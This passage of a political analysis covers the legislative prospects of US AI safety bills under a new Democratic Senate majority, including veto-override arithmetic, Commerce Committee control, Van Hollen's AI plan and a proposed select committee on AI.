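A veto override is much harder. It would need 11 Republican senators, a quarter of those in the chamber, and 31 House Republicans, about 18% of those there. The two-thirds requirement applies only to members who vote, so absences lower the number of votes needed. If five Republican senators stayed away, 64 votes would be enough and Democrats would need eight Republicans. Some senators might find it easier to miss a vote than to oppose Trump openly, but 13 of the 44 Republicans would still have to either vote for the override or be absent.

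Members of Congress also find it easier to support a bill than to override a president of their own party. In Trump's first term, Congress overrode only one veto, of the annual defense bill, on January 1, 2021. Republicans had strong reasons to save that bill, so AI safety rules attached to a defense bill would have a better chance of surviving a veto than the same rules in a standalone bill.

A Democratic majority could weaken the 60-vote rule, since a simple majority can change how the Senate applies its rules. This would do little to help an AI bill become law while Trump is president, because a bill passed with only Democratic votes would not have enough support to override his veto.

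Senators Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, and Steve Daines, a Montana Republican, have proposed a different change. Under one part of their plan, certain bipartisan bills that committees have approved would get faster floor consideration but need a two-thirds majority to pass, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* (2026). With all senators voting, that means 67 votes, so a safety bill would need 11 Republicans instead of four. But a bill that passed this way would have enough Senate support to override a veto, if its supporters voted the same way again.

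Since an override is unlikely, getting Trump to sign is the more realistic aim. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested to AP that Democrats align their proposals with a legislative framework the White House published in March. In it, the White House asked Congress to protect children, keep electricity costs from surging, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and educate Americans about AI. None of the five requests covers catastrophic risk. In practice, Democrats would be adding things Trump wants to a safety bill, and Daniels doubted they could easily do that and still convince voters that the bill met all their concerns.

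### Who controls the markup

Cantwell will probably chair the Commerce Committee, although no chairmanship is official until Democrats take the majority on January 3, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026). The chair chooses the text the committee starts from, and other senators need the votes to change it. Under Cruz, that text would have been the three senators' draft. Cantwell is more likely to start from the framework she released in October. According to Crowell & Moring, that framework would require developers to report failures of critical safeguards and unsafe self-improvement by AI systems.

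Cantwell will also have more bargaining power from January. In September Cruz could refuse to hold a markup, and Cantwell could only advise her colleagues against the draft. From January she can send a bill to the floor with Democratic votes alone if her party stays united. Cruz will then have influence mainly because Democrats need a few Republicans to end debate.

House Democrats can pass an AI bill without Republican votes, so they can change a bipartisan text on their own. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may advance it without Obernolte, her Republican co-author, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Senate Democrats who took the same approach could lose the Republican votes they need.

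Democrats also controlled the Senate in 2023 and 2024 without passing a major AI law. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) recall that Schumer held nine private forums with technology executives and others, and that several bipartisan bills still failed. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg partly blame the secrecy, which kept the press and the public from learning much about the proposals. They are not neutral, since they had objected to the private meetings at the time. But their criticism applies equally to the unpublished Senate draft.

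Committee chairs can hold hearings and usually issue subpoenas without Trump's signature. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects many Democratic promises to investigate AI and technology companies. A committee could, for example, ask the companies that signed the accord for their first audit reports. That would make the accord somewhat harder to ignore but would not make it law.

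### The dispute over a select committee

On September 29, Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico proposed a bipartisan Senate select committee on AI (Keith, 2026). The idea became part of the Democratic leadership race in November. John Hickenlooper of Colorado, who had not endorsed Schumer or his challenger, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, wrote to both on November 19. He asked for a "day-one plan for responsible regulation" and suggested a select committee to "complement the work of our other relevant committees" (Hickenlooper, 2026).

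Van Hollen answered with a plan for a joint House and Senate committee. He also promised to pursue basic AI safety legislation in his first 100 days as leader, IBTimes UK reported. His proposals included liability for harm from models that companies use only internally, and compulsory independent evaluations of the leading companies (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*).

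Supporters argue that AI cuts across too many subjects for any one committee. A safety bill might involve the Commerce Department, homeland security, the intelligence agencies and the courts, each handled by a committee with a different chair. A single panel could build expertise and keep the issue in public view. Existing chairs have less to gain from such a panel. Ron Wyden of Oregon, who is in line to chair the Finance Committee, told AP he would want to see the specifics, and Sanders did not immediately endorse the idea. Cruz said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense." In the House, some incoming chairs were lobbying against a similar panel to protect their jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report cited by Lau and colleagues.

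Hickenlooper's letter does not settle whether the new committee could write and approve bills. Some select committees can, including the Senate's intelligence committee, while others only investigate. If an AI committee could approve bills, Cantwell might lose control of the markup, and the three senators' successors would have to start with a new set of members. If it could only hold hearings, the Commerce Committee would keep the bill and senators would gain another place to question the companies. Setting up any new committee would take time early in the Congress.

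When Schumer won the leadership vote on December 1, he had not said whether he supported a joint committee. His spokeswoman had said he was working with the incoming committee chairs on an AI agenda, which suggests he may prefer to leave the work to them. AP reported three days later that lawmakers had not decided.

### What the draft is still worth

Democrats have little reason to adopt the Senate draft as it stands. Two of the three senators who wrote it will be in the minority, and the third is leaving. The text is unpublished, and the 2023 bill it grew out of predates the incidents that made AI safety urgent for many members. Democrats who waited for a better bargaining position now have one, and Cantwell has her own framework.

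The work on the bipartisan bill could still save Democrats time in looking for Republican votes. Klobuchar's office spent months learning what Thune and Cruz would accept, and the senators had at least discussed language on government testing, court review and state laws. A Republican who helped write a provision may also find it harder to call it an attack on innovation when it appears in a Democratic bill.

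Democrats would give up less by keeping some parts than others. Having a judge quickly review any order to block a model would meet one of Cruz's main demands and still let the government act in an emergency. Keeping testing optional might attract more Republicans, but it would sacrifice the protection that Cantwell and many other Democrats held out for in September.
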